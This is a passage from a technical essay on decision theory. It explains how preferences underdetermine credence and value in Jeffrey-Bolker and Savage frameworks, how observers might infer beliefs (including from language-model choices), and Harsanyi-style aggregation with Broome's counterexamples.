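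Savage's theorem still shows that there is only one probability, provided that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Karni objects that this condition is a convention about how to write the numbers, which the agent's choices cannot confirm. Jacques Drèze raised the issue in 1961, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane later pressed it particularly hard. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) infers from their argument that, for any finite set of states, we could describe everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same probabilities, such as equal ones for every state. All the differences in their betting would then come from what they valued in each state.

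P3 and P4 do not exclude such descriptions. Their purpose is to keep utility independent of the state, but they rule out only some kinds of dependence. If small sums mattered more to the householder in a flood and large sums mattered more without one, she might bet on a flood for £10 and against it for £10,000, which would violate P4. But if a flood triples the value of every sum, she bets on the same event whatever the sum, and her choices satisfy both axioms.

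Even a probability of zero can be ambiguous. Someone who wouldn't pay a penny for a bet that pays out if civilisation collapses may be certain that it won't collapse, or she may think that it could but that money would then be useless. Baccelli points out that we can't tell which is true from her choices between gambles.

### One factor for each state and one number c

The householder's probabilities and values, like the traveller's, can change together as long as their product stays the same. But the householder's probabilities can be multiplied by a different factor in each state. With a hundred states, ninety-nine of these factors can be chosen freely, and the last is fixed because the probabilities must add up to 1. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the factor is 1 + cV, so only c can be chosen freely.

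The householder's method wouldn't work for the traveller. Suppose we multiplied her probability for the city by 1.6 and her probabilities for the other three places by 0.8, and divided each place's desirability by the same factor as its probability was multiplied by. The new probabilities would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1. But the city and the village would both have a desirability of 0.625, even though she prefers the city.

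The householder avoids this problem because every act in Savage's theory covers all the states. The states' probabilities always sum to 1, so only the sum of the products of probability and utility matters. A proposition such as "city or village" covers only some of the possibilities, so we have to divide by its probability to find its desirability. Arbitrary factors change these probabilities in ways that disturb the ranking.

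The householder could not use the traveller's method either. Karni's rule divides the utility of all outcomes in a state by the same number, whereas the traveller's method divides by 1 + cV, which varies from outcome to outcome. Under Savage's assumptions, applying the traveller's method to gambles would change their order, as it did when the coin decided between the city and the badlands.

The two theories also differ in what they determine about value. If, during a flood, the householder's first £100 is worth twice as much to her as her second £100, this is true in every description that fits her bets. The traveller's ranking doesn't determine such ratios. Baccelli concludes that gambles leave belief essentially undetermined but determine the utility scale, except for its zero and unit, within each state the agent doesn't treat as impossible. Most decision theorists want a measurement of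 utility to determine that scale.

Baccelli then describes a further freedom, in which probabilities and utilities can depend on the act as well as the state. This makes c = 0.5 possible again. Suppose the traveller believes that coin tosses tend to land in her favour. She gives heads a probability of 0.75 when heads takes her to the city and tails to the badlands, and gives tails 0.75 when the two places are swapped. With desirabilities of 0.667 and −2, both gambles are worth 0 to her, as they would be to someone with c = 0 and no such superstition. Similar adjustments, with utilities that also vary from act to act, work for every other gamble. The coin therefore rules out c = 0.5 only if we assume that her belief about the coin doesn't depend on what she has at stake.

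Finance has an example of moving value into probability. Suppose investors think a boom and a slump equally likely, but an extra pound is worth twice as much to them in a slump. Ignoring interest, a promise of £1 in a slump will cost about 67p, and a promise of £1 in a boom about 33p. Traders can treat these prices as probabilities, which they call *risk-neutral*, and value any asset by its average payment. A share that pays £90 in a boom and £60 in a slump is worth £70 on this basis, although its average payment at the investors' real probabilities is £75. This method makes the slump more probable, as a negative c would. But its weights depend on how useful an extra pound would be in each state, which need not match how good or bad the state is. An extra pound would be worthless in a wasteland with no shops, so the wasteland's risk-neutral probability would be close to zero, while a negative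 c would make it *more* probable because it is so bad.

### Finding equally good outcomes from choices

Using the wrong probabilities can have practical consequences. An insurer might describe customers' present choices perfectly but be wrong about their beliefs. Karni notes that when customers can influence their own risks, this insurer may mispredict what they will prefer after they receive new information. It might then offer a policy they are happy to buy but that gives them too little reason to be careful.

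Karni's remedy is to give the agent more options. Suppose a patient can change her diet to reduce her risk of a heart attack and can also buy insurance. Before deciding, she may see the result of a blood test. Karni asks her to rank plans that specify a diet and an insurance policy for each possible result. Some policy might pay just enough after a heart attack to make her as well off as if she had stayed healthy. With that policy, a test result that changes how much a diet would protect her gives her no reason to change how she weighs one diet against another. Karni uses this pattern to identify the policy from her choices, without assuming that equal sums of money are equally valuable in health and in illness. Once we know which payments make health and illness equally good, we can obtain a unique set of probabilities for each diet.

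This replaces Savage's convention with something that choices can reveal, and it avoids gambles in which a coin toss determines someone's health. But it works only if such a policy exists. If the heart attack would kill her, perhaps no payment could make up for it, and Karni's method would then have no equally good outcomes with which to separate her beliefs from her values.

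## What an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs

Suppose an observer cannot offer the traveller any gambles, but knows how she ranks every proposition. The observer can work out every representation of her ranking, but doesn't know which one describes her. Apart from the choice of scale, there is one representation for each c between −1 and 1. Her preferences reveal exactly those facts about her beliefs that hold in every representation.

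### Comparisons on which every representation agrees

Joyce uses this idea to define an agent's *manifest confidence ranking*, in which X is at least as likely as Y if and only if P(X) ≥ P(Y) in every representation of her preferences. Her actual confidence ranking records which propositions she thinks are more likely than others. The manifest ranking is the part of it that someone could discover from her preferences alone.

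As we saw, a comparison of probabilities that holds at both extremes of c holds everywhere in between, so we only need to check the extremes. If Y is more likely than X at one extreme, it is also more likely at permitted values of c close to that extreme.

The city world is manifestly likelier than the swamp, although neither proposition implies the other. Its probability stays at 0.5 as c goes from −1 to 1, while the swamp's falls from 0.375 to 0.125. The manifest ranking doesn't compare the city and the village, because their probabilities are close to 0 and 0.125 near c = −1 but close to 0.5 and 0.375 near c = 1. It doesn't compare any other two of the four destinations either, because all four are equally likely at c = 0, and moving c in one direction makes the better of the two likelier while moving it in the other makes the worse likelier.

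If we ignore details finer than the destination, the traveller has fifteen propositions to rank, which make 105 pairs. In 50 of these, one proposition implies the other, so logic alone settles which is at least as likely. Her preferences settle 17 more and leave 38 open.

A reply in the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes this as a form of imprecision built into the framework. But the traveller herself may have exact probabilities, as Ana and Ben do about their grant, even though other people can't infer them exactly from her preferences.

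### Incoherent beliefs with rational preferences

Joyce proposes a minimal requirement, which he calls coherence, for how an agent's own confidence ranking should relate to the manifest one. If every representation makes X more likely than Y, she must be more confident of X than of Y. The traveller would violate this requirement if she were more confident of the swamp than of the city world. Where the representations disagree, coherence doesn't constrain the agent's ranking.

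This allows some strange beliefs. Suppose the traveller is more confident of reaching the city than of reaching the village, but also more confident of missing the city than of missing the village. No probabilities could fit both opinions, since the probability of missing a place is 1 minus the probability of reaching it. Yet neither opinion violates coherence, because representations with a positive c fit one and those with a negative c fit the other.

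Joyce's Result 1 generalises the example. If an agent's preferences are bounded, they can satisfy Bolker's axioms and cohere with her beliefs even if no probability function fits those beliefs.

This is a problem for Ramsey, Savage and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who all tried to derive the laws of probability from rational preference. They hoped that anyone whose preferences were rational, and whose beliefs fitted her preferences, would have beliefs that obeyed those laws. When only one probability fits the preferences, every comparison is manifest and the derivation succeeds. With bounded preferences in Jeffrey's theory, it succeeds only in part. The traveller's preferences force her to treat coin tosses she doesn't care about as probability theory requires, because neutral propositions have the same probability in every representation, but they don't force her to be consistent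 about the city and the village.

One could strengthen coherence by requiring a single representation to agree with all of an agent's opinions about likelihood. This would rule out the inconsistent traveller, but it assumes that the agent's opinions fit a probability function, which is what the project was supposed to prove.

Joyce considers two other ways to save the derivation. One is to say that a rational agent has no opinions about likelihood beyond the manifest ones. Joyce rejects this because he doesn't think that what people can believe depends on what they want. The other is to adopt a theory such as Savage's instead. Joyce replies that such theories get a unique probability only by using implausible prospects, such as Savage's constant acts. When two events are at opposite ends of someone's ranking, there may be no plausible way to attach equally good outcomes to both.

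Joyce concludes that the laws of probability are a separate requirement on belief. Someone willing to rank impossible gambles can resist this conclusion, but anyone who prefers Jeffrey's theory because it avoids such gambles should probably accept it.

### Watching the agent learn

The observer might find out more by waiting for the traveller to learn something. As we saw, learning which path she is on doesn't change her probabilities for the worlds at c = 0, but at c = 0.5 learning she is on the left path raises her probability for the city world to 0.667. If these are different reactions to the same news, they might show in her preferences.

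Observing how an agent's preferences change when she learns something does not help an observer choose between the representations of her earlier preferences. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that if someone becomes certain of E and her underlying values stay the same, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". So after learning E, she prefers A to B exactly when she used to prefer "A and E" to "B and E". Her old ranking already included both of these propositions, so the observer could have predicted all her new preferences before she learned anything, and every representation would have given the same predictions.

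After she has learned E, T is as desirable as E used to be. If we subtract V(E) from every desirability, T returns to 0. Schwarz treats this as a mere change of scale and credits the point to Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977). Once we have done this, the updated representations are still related by a transformation of the familiar kind, but c has become

c/(1 + cV(E)).

For the left path and c = 0.5, this is 0.5/1.125 = 0.444. In the original representation, the city is now worth 0.75 more than T and has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying this probability by 1 + 0.444 × 0.75 gives 0.667, as before. So the two representations still assign her different beliefs but the same preferences.

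An observer who arrived only after the traveller had learned her path would know less about her beliefs than one who had seen her old ranking. Her new ranking covers only the city and the swamp, and it fits any probability for the city strictly between 0 and 1. The old ranking limits this probability to less than 0.8 because it included the badlands, which were bad enough to keep c below 1. Her preferences no longer reflect that limit now that she has ruled out the badlands.

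### Evidence that leaves her unsure

People often learn something without becoming certain of it. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey says that conditioning on a proposition is the right way to update only if the proposition's relevance to every other proposition hasn't changed and one now fully believes it. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence drops the requirement of full belief.

Suppose the traveller glimpses a landmark through fog, which makes her more confident that she is on the left path. Her probabilities *given* that she is on the left path don't change, and neither do her probabilities given that she is on the right path. With E for the left path, her new probability for any proposition A is

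P_new(A) = P_new(E) × P(A given E) + P_new(not E) × P(A given not E).

Suppose the glimpse triples the odds of left against right. The table shows the effect in two representations of her preferences. Both keep their old desirability scales, so T no longer has desirability 0.

| | c = 0, before | c = 0, after | c = 0.5, before | c = 0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the left path | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.794 |
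| Probability of the city world | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.588 |
| Desirability of the city world | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Desirability of T | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Desirability of the village world | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.286 |

She used to be indifferent between the two worlds and now prefers the city world. Both representations give this preference and the same new preferences overall. To triple the odds of E, we multiply P and Q by 3 for every proposition that implies E, leave them unchanged for every proposition that excludes E, and then rescale. Since P′ and Q′ are fixed combinations of P and Q, we get the same result whether we transform the measures before or after the tripling. The same factor of 3 therefore produces the same new ranking for every c.

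Conversely, a different factor would have produced a different ranking, because each path could lead to better or worse places. So the observer can tell from the change in her preferences that the glimpse tripled the odds of the left path, but not how confident she was to begin with. The odds could have risen from 1 to 3 or from 1.29 to 3.86.

The odds of left against right are the only odds that must change by the same factor in every representation. The odds of the city world against the village world stay at 1 when c = 0 but rise to 1.43 when c = 0.5, because her path is evidence about her world only in the second case.

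All of this assumes that the traveller's underlying values stay fixed while her beliefs change. If this holds in one representation, it holds in all of them, but it may not be true of people. *The kinematics of belief and desire* treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as the mechanical result of adding information to fixed desires. If values can change too, an observer can infer even less from her choices. She could go to bed with c = 0 and wake up with c = 0.5, more hopeful about where she is going and less excited by the good places, with all her preferences unchanged.

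### One judgement is enough

The observer is missing surprisingly little, since the probability of one non-neutral proposition X is enough to determine c, as we saw. If P and V are any representation of the agent's preferences and P\* is her actual probability, Joyce's formula is

c = [P\*(X) − P(X)]/[P(X)V(X)].

This is the equation P\* = P + cQ, solved for c. Suppose the traveller tells us that her probability for the left path is 0.45. In the original representation its probability is 0.5 and its desirability is 0.25, so

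c = (0.45 − 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.25) = −0.4.

It follows that her probabilities for the city, village, swamp and badlands are 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. With the unit a = 1, her desirabilities, in the same order, are 1.67, 0.63, −0.42 and −0.71. We now know that she is rather pessimistic, which we could not have learned from her ranking alone.

Her answer could also have conflicted with her preferences. An answer of 0.7 would have required c = 1.6, which is outside the permitted range. No representation of her preferences gives the left path a probability as high as 0.7, so either her report would be wrong or her beliefs wouldn't fit her preferences.

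The best proposition to ask about is one with a large Q, positive or negative, because an error in the answer then has less effect on our estimate of c. A neutral proposition is useless because the formula would divide by 0. If the traveller's answer about the left path is off by 0.02, our estimate of c is off by 0.16, and our estimate of the city's probability is off by 0.04. The same error about "city or village", which has three times the Q, puts the city's probability off by only 0.013.

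Her preferences already fix the probabilities of coin tosses she doesn't care about, so instead of asking her for a number, we can ask whether she thinks the left path is more likely than, say, heads on one toss. Each well-chosen question of this kind halves the range of c, and ten narrow it to about 0.002.

Joyce's Result 2 starts with an agent who ranks propositions both by preference and by confidence. Her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, and her confidence ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms for comparative probability and a continuity condition. Two further conditions link the rankings. The first is that she may treat a proposition as having no chance only if joining it with "or" to something better or worse never makes a difference to her. The second applies when X is at least as good as Y, and Z is better than both and incompatible with both. If she nevertheless ranks "X or Z"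 below "Y or Z", X must have more weight relative to Z than Y does, so she must be at least as confident of X as of Y. A mirror-image rule applies when Z is worse than both. Under these conditions, exactly one probability function fits both rankings.

Result 2 can't be used to derive the laws of probability from preference, because de Finetti's axioms are already most of those laws. Joyce accepts this objection, since he thinks the laws need separate support anyway. A more practical problem is that our observer can't see a confidence ranking in a person's choices.

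Another approach keeps to preferences but adds more things to rank. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, includes conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled", and proves that the probability is then unique. To see why, consider "if the traveller goes left, she reaches the city". With T at 0, Bradley's rule values this at

P(left) × [V(city) − V(left)].

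At c = 0 this is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is better than "anywhere but the badlands" at 0.333. At c = 0.5 it is 0.5625 × 0.444 = 0.25, which is worse than "anywhere but the badlands" at 0.286. So we would learn something about c from her preference between these two prospects that we could not learn from any preference between ordinary propositions.

The proof assumes, as Bradley did to repair Ramsey's proof, that some further condition can make any prospect exactly as good as any other. This assumption fails for the traveller's badlands, and Joyce objects to its use in an earlier version of Bradley's theory. Bradley admits that it is strong but considers it a technical convenience that doesn't distort the result. Bradley also says that an agent's choices reflect her attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly. We would probably have to ask her about them, and then it seems simpler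 to ask how likely she thinks the left path is.

### When we see only the choices

So far the observer has known the traveller's whole ranking, but nobody can observe all of it. If she goes left at the fork, we learn only that she likes the left path at least as well as the right. She can't choose which world to be in, so her choices can't directly show how she ranks the two worlds. Someone who was sure of being in the village world, loved swamps and hated villages would also go left.

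*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which discusses Bolker's theorem alongside Savage's, describes a circular problem. We can't infer an agent's preferences from its actions without knowing its beliefs, or infer its beliefs without knowing something about what it values.

If we know what an agent values, its behaviour can reveal a great deal about its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must choose between two medical treatments when a hidden condition determines which of them works. Suppose treatment A can cure only patients who have the condition, and treatment B only those who don't. We tell the agent what proportion of patients have the condition, and vary that proportion to see when the agent switches from B to A. If it cares only about cures and switches at 40%, it must think A is one and a half times as effective on patients with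 the condition as B is on those without it, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1.

A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains, extends this trick to much more complicated settings. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of such changes reveals an approximate model of how the relevant part of its environment works. But the theorem requires us to know the agent's goal. If we don't, we can't rule out that the agent that switches at 40% thinks the treatments equally effective and values a cure by A one and a half times as much, perhaps because A has fewer side effects. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model, even in principle.

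Even when we know an agent's goal, its choices may be too coarse to reveal its beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares how people and ChatGPT judge which of two cages a sample came from. Someone who always picks the likelier cage will choose A whether her probability for it is 0.51 or 0.99, so a continuum of beliefs is consistent with error-free choices. If she sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them more often when the probabilities are close to even, the pattern of her errors contains information about her beliefs, and in principle we can recover them with enough data.

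One way to separate belief from value is to ask for preferences between outcomes with stated probabilities. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) does this to obtain a unique utility. But a method that works in principle may need far more data than anyone has. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested how well an agent's beliefs and utilities can be recovered from simulated choices. In the statistical model, an agent is more likely to choose an option the higher its expected utility, and the model also estimates how closely the agent's choices track expected utility. It estimated this sensitivity well but recovered the beliefs and utilities poorly, because errors in one could offset errors in the other.

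Helzner then added choices with stated probabilities, which would determine the utilities given unlimited data. At realistic sample sizes, they reduced uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1% compared with the same number of ordinary choices. Helzner also applied the method to two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to compare how closely their choices followed expected utility under different settings. Because the study's model of choice follows Savage, its trade-off is more like the one facing the householder by the river than the traveller's. Still, the study shows that the gambles that separate belief from value in Savage's theory may do little to separate them in a real data set.

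We can ask a language model for a probability, as we can ask the traveller, but it is hard to know whether the answer has anything to do with what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition, and separately asked them to choose an action for the same patient. They then tested whether the stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind the actions, without assuming anything about which outcomes the models preferred.

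One test checks whether the action helps to predict the true diagnosis once we know the stated probability. If it does, the model was using information that it left out of its stated probability. The other test checks whether the choice of actions shifts in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. In four medical settings, the models' actions contained information about the diagnosis that was missing from their stated probabilities, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

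These tests can show that a stated probability is not the belief behind a model's actions, but they can't confirm that it is at the right level. A model that overstated the probability of illness for every patient, but kept the patients in the same order with no new ties, would still pass both tests, because overstating wouldn't change the information in its answers or the direction in which its actions shift. Using one of those answers in Joyce's formula would give the wrong value of c.

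## Comparing and combining the preferences of several people

If we know only two people's rankings, we can't ask whether their probabilities are equal, because each ranking usually fits many probabilities. But we can ask whether a single probability would fit both rankings. Let us say that people *agree about probability* when their rankings have representations with a common P. With T at 0, two people agree if there are permitted numbers c₁ and c₂ such that

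P₁ + c₁Q₁ = P₂ + c₂Q₂.

Agreement about probability in this sense is a relation between rankings, so it doesn't imply that people have the same credences. Ana and Ben agree because they have the same ranking, even though Ben is more confident of a full award.

Some disagreements about probability remain under every transformation, because transformations don't change the probabilities of neutral propositions. For example, if one person thinks a coin is fair, another thinks it is biased, and neither cares how it lands, no transformation will make them agree on the probability of heads.

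### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about social preferences, meaning a ranking of prospects on behalf of a whole group. It assumes that the social ranking and each person's own ranking are coherent, which means that they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that the social ranking respects unanimity, in two ways:

1. If everyone ranks A and B level, so does the social ranking.
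2. If everyone ranks A at least as high as B, and someone ranks it higher, the social ranking puts A higher.

We can therefore represent the social ranking by a sum of utilities, one for each person. Harsanyi believed this supports utilitarianism, but Broome thinks that may be an overstatement. The theorem doesn't determine how much each person counts, because we can still choose the unit for each person's utility.

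Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows the same objective probabilities. When people have different beliefs, they can all prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who are about to receive a cake. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half a cake and 0 to no cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Both would rather bet the cake on its colour, with all of it going to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, than split it equally, because each expects a utility of 27 from the bet and 20 from the split. But the bet yields a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, and the split yields 40, so someone who gives Alice and Bob equal weight will prefer the split whatever probability she assigns to red.

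*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) links the difficulty of respecting everyone's preferences to agreements of this kind, known as *spurious unanimity*. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin uses a theory of gambles where each outcome has the same value in every state. He proves that if two people have different probabilities, and their utilities differ by more than a choice of zero, unit and sign, then no coherent social ranking meets both of the conditions above. If we require only that the social ranking follow any strict preference that both people share, it has to be identical to one person's ranking. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of impossibility to people whose preferences are incomplete and whose beliefs don't fit a single probability.

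One response is to let the value of an outcome depend on the state, as it did for the householder by the river. Mongin shows that adding people's utilities then always respects unanimity, but this is because their preferences no longer determine their probabilities. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane similarly found that this approach allows a continuum of possible compromises between two people but leaves each person's beliefs and values extremely underdetermined.

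Another response, which Broome once defended, is to apply the unanimity requirement only to final outcomes, where differences in belief supposedly don't matter. This response isn't available in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which has no final outcomes. That is one reason Broome tested Harsanyi's theorem in their theory.

### When only Q adds

Broome begins with a weak condition. For each person, there must be some proposition that matters to her and that everyone else finds neutral. If the individual and social rankings satisfy Bolker's axioms and the social ranking respects unanimity, then with suitable units

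Q_social = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_h,

where h is the number of people. The social desirability is this sum divided by the social probability. If everyone's ranking and the social ranking have representations with a common P, we can divide each term by the same P, and the social desirability is the sum of the individual ones. If they have no common P, Harsanyi's conclusion fails.

Broome proves that unanimity requires everyone, and the social ranking, to assign the same probability to any proposition that everyone finds neutral. Suppose that nobody cares whether it rains tonight, and that rain has a probability of 0.3 for Carla but 0.5 in the social ranking. Take a coin that nobody cares about and everyone considers fair, and let G be good news for Carla alone that is incompatible with both rain and heads. Everyone else finds "G or rain" and "G or heads" neutral. The social ranking is also indifferent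 between them, because rain and heads have the same social probability. But Carla prefers "G or rain", because she considers rain less likely than heads, so G is more probable given "G or rain" than given "G or heads". Since everyone else is indifferent, unanimity requires the social ranking to share her preference, which contradicts its indifference.

Broome's proof also implies that any remaining difference between two of the probabilities is a combination of people's Q measures. Carla's choice of c can add or remove a multiple of her own Q but not of anyone else's, so it may not be possible to make all the probabilities equal.

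### Broome's counterexample

Suppose that a number between 0 and 1 will come up at random, and that Carla and Dan both consider every value equally likely. Carla wants a number above 1/2, and Dan wants one between 1/4 and 3/4. Each has a desirability of 1 for getting what they want and −1 for not getting it. Let P be their common probability, with Q₁ for Carla and Q₂ for Dan. Broome defines the social measures as

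P_social = P + (Q₁ − Q₂)/4,
Q_social = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2.

| Range of the number | Carla's V | Dan's V | Social P | Social Q | Social V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 3/8 | −1/4 | −2/3 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

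To check unanimity, divide the social Q by the social P, and then divide top and bottom by P:

V_social = 2(V₁ + V₂)/(4 + V₁ − V₂).

Propositions that Carla and Dan both rank equally therefore have the same social desirability. Social desirability rises whenever V₁ or V₂ rises and the other doesn't fall, because both lie between −1 and 1. So the social ranking respects unanimity.

But no single probability fits all three rankings. Carla's possible probabilities are P + c₁Q₁ and Dan's are P + c₂Q₂, and these are equal only when both are P. The social ranking's possible probabilities are

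P + (c/2 + 1/4)Q₁ + (c/2 − 1/4)Q₂.

The social ranking cannot have P as its probability, because c would have to be both −1/2 and 1/2. Yet any two of the three rankings share a probability. Carla's and Dan's rankings share P, Carla's and the social ranking share P + Q₁/2, and Dan's and the social ranking share P − Q₂/2.

Direct calculation also shows that no choice of representations makes Carla's and Dan's desirabilities add up to the social one. For the sum to match on the four quarters, Carla and Dan need equal units and opposite values of c, and the social c must be 0. The sum then matches on the range from 0 to 1/2 only if Carla's c is 1/3, and on the range from 1/2 to 1 only if it is 1/5.

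### Two assumptions that restore the theorem

Broome recovers Harsanyi's theorem by adding two assumptions. The first is that everyone's preferences are unbounded. The second is that for every person and every proposition A, there is a proposition that this person ranks equally with A and everyone else finds neutral.

To see why these are enough, take a proposition A that matters only to Carla. Since the social probability can differ from hers only by a combination of Q measures, and Q(A) is 0 for everyone else,

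P_social(A) = P₁(A) × [1 + kV₁(A)]

for some fixed number k. If her preferences are unbounded and we can always find such an A, k must be 0, just as c must for a single agent with unbounded preferences. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so all the probabilities are equal. In the counterexample k is 1/4, which is possible because Carla's desirabilities never fall below −1.

Both assumptions are hard to accept. The first requires everyone to have unbounded preferences, which Broome calls "asking for a large coincidence". The second requires something that is as bad for one person as nuclear war, which is near the bottom of most people's rankings, but that leaves everyone else indifferent. Neither assumption is strictly necessary, because people's probabilities might happen to agree.

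Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers more utility functions to choose from when looking for a sum, so Broome had expected Harsanyi's theorem to be easier to prove there. But the theorem must cover every social ranking that respects unanimity, and without gambles there are fewer preferences on which people can be unanimous. He suggests that the theorem may work in other theories only because they require unanimity to count for causally impossible gambles too.

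The counterexample supports this suggestion. Suppose a fair coin could determine whether the number falls above or below 1/2. At the desirabilities in the table, Carla and Dan would both value this gamble at 0, but its social value would be (2/5 − 2/3)/2 = −2/15. The social ranking would therefore violate unanimity if it had to cover the gamble. Other choices of c would lead to the same conflict over other gambles.

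McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a very general version of Harsanyi's theorem that makes a similar requirement explicit. They assume that the combined range of the individual and social representations is convex. For Carla and Dan, this would require a proposition with the same three values as the gamble (0, 0 and −2/15). No such proposition exists, because any proposition that Carla and Dan both find neutral has a social desirability of 0.

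Broome has more confidence in a version of the theorem about what is *good* for people rather than what they prefer. He argues that comparing uncertain prospects by how good they are already presupposes one probability for everyone, so this version needs only his weak condition.

### Adding people's arrows

One suggestion, from the same source as the traveller's example, is to merge a group's preferences by averaging its members' arrows, though the details are not worked out there. The group's P would be the average of its members' P, and its Q would be the average of their Q. The result satisfies the averaging formula and keeps every probability positive.

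If everyone uses the same P, the group's desirability is simply the average of theirs, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Otherwise, the average arrow weights each person's desirability for a proposition by how likely that person thinks it is, and this can violate unanimity. Suppose Carla and Dan are waiting for one of three results, X, Y or Z:

| Result | Carla: P | Carla: V | Dan: P | Dan: V | Average arrow: P | Average arrow: V |
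|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Y | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | −3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Z | 0.5 | −2.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Carla and Dan both prefer X to Y, but averaging their arrows puts Y above X. Carla likes both results and thinks Y is likelier, so her enthusiasm counts mainly towards Y. Dan dislikes both and thinks X is likelier, so his dislike counts mainly against X. Changing the values of c while keeping the same units doesn't reverse the average ranking, because Q stays the same. The average Q is −0.25 for X and 0.25 for Y, so X is always worse than T and Y is always better.

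The group's ranking also depends on which representations we add. Suppose we change Carla's representation by c₁ and Dan's by c₂. Unless Q₁ and Q₂ are proportional, the group's ranking stays the same only if c₁ = c₂. In Broome's counterexample, if we average Carla's and Dan's arrows as they stand, a number above 1/2 and a number between 1/4 and 3/4 are equally good for the group. Applying c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ = −1/2 first doesn't change Carla's or Dan's own preferences, but the average is then Broome's social pair, which ranks a number between 1/4 and 3/4 higher, at 2/3 against 2/5.

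Both of these averages respect unanimity, but an average can violate it even when people share a probability. Suppose we give Carla less weight by reducing her desirabilities to 0.1 and −0.1, which allows c₁ to be as high as 9. With c₁ = 9 and c₂ = 0, the average arrow has a desirability of 0.82 for a number between 1/4 and 1/2, but only 0.38 for one between 1/2 and 3/4. Carla prefers the second range and Dan is indifferent, so the average violates unanimity.

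Averaging arrows can still work where adding desirabilities can't. In Broome's other counterexample, two people have unbounded preferences and different probabilities for a random number x. The first thinks high numbers are more likely, and the second thinks low ones are. For the news that x is above 0.9, their probabilities are 0.145 and 0.055, and their desirabilities are about 2.55 and 5.09. Averaging their arrows gives this news a social probability of 0.1 and a social desirability of about 3.25. The resulting social ranking always respects unanimity, although no representation makes it a sum of individual desirabilities.

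This is possible because the two people's interests are closely connected. For each person, V − 1 equals the same measure divided by that person's probability, so they agree about which propositions have a desirability above 1. When one finds a proposition neutral, the other's desirability for it is between −2 and 2/3. Broome's second assumption therefore fails, because no proposition is neutral for one person and extremely good or bad for the other.

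The suggestion about arrows was meant for groups choosing a joint plan, and it works much better for that purpose. Critch and Russell consider a machine that acts for several people and chooses a plan before it observes anything. They prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for someone without being worse for someone else, exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, each calculated using that person's own beliefs. After an observation, each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they had given to the observation.

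If the initial weights are equal, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1 when the cake is red. Giving the whole cake to Alice then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. These scores are sums of Q, apart from a factor for how likely each action is. If Alice and Bob agree on how likely each action is given the colour, this factor cancels when we divide by the summed P, leaving the same denominator for every action. Adding arrows therefore ranks the actions correctly. A machine that kept the weights fixed after seeing the colour could not give both Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27. But Bob gets nothing if the cake is red, so the plan works only if he is still willing to honour the agreement after seeing the colour.

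## Whether credence and value are separate things

When we say that Ben is more confident of a full award than Ana is, we assume a difference in belief that their identical rankings don't show. The following argument concludes that there is no such difference:

1. An agent's preferences settle everything that is true of her credences.
2. Her preferences settle her credences only up to the transformation.
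3. So there are no facts about her credences except those on which every representation agrees.

If the argument is sound, Ana and Ben have the same beliefs and desires, and we have only described them in different numbers, like one temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The traveller who goes to bed with c = 0 and wakes up with c = 0.5 hasn't changed. There are still some facts about her beliefs, such as her probability of 1/2 for heads on a coin she doesn't care about. But there is no fact about whether she thinks the city likelier than the swamp, or about how much more she values one place than another. Credence and value would then be two parts of our description of her preferences, and we could choose how to divide the description between them.

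### What Jeffrey held

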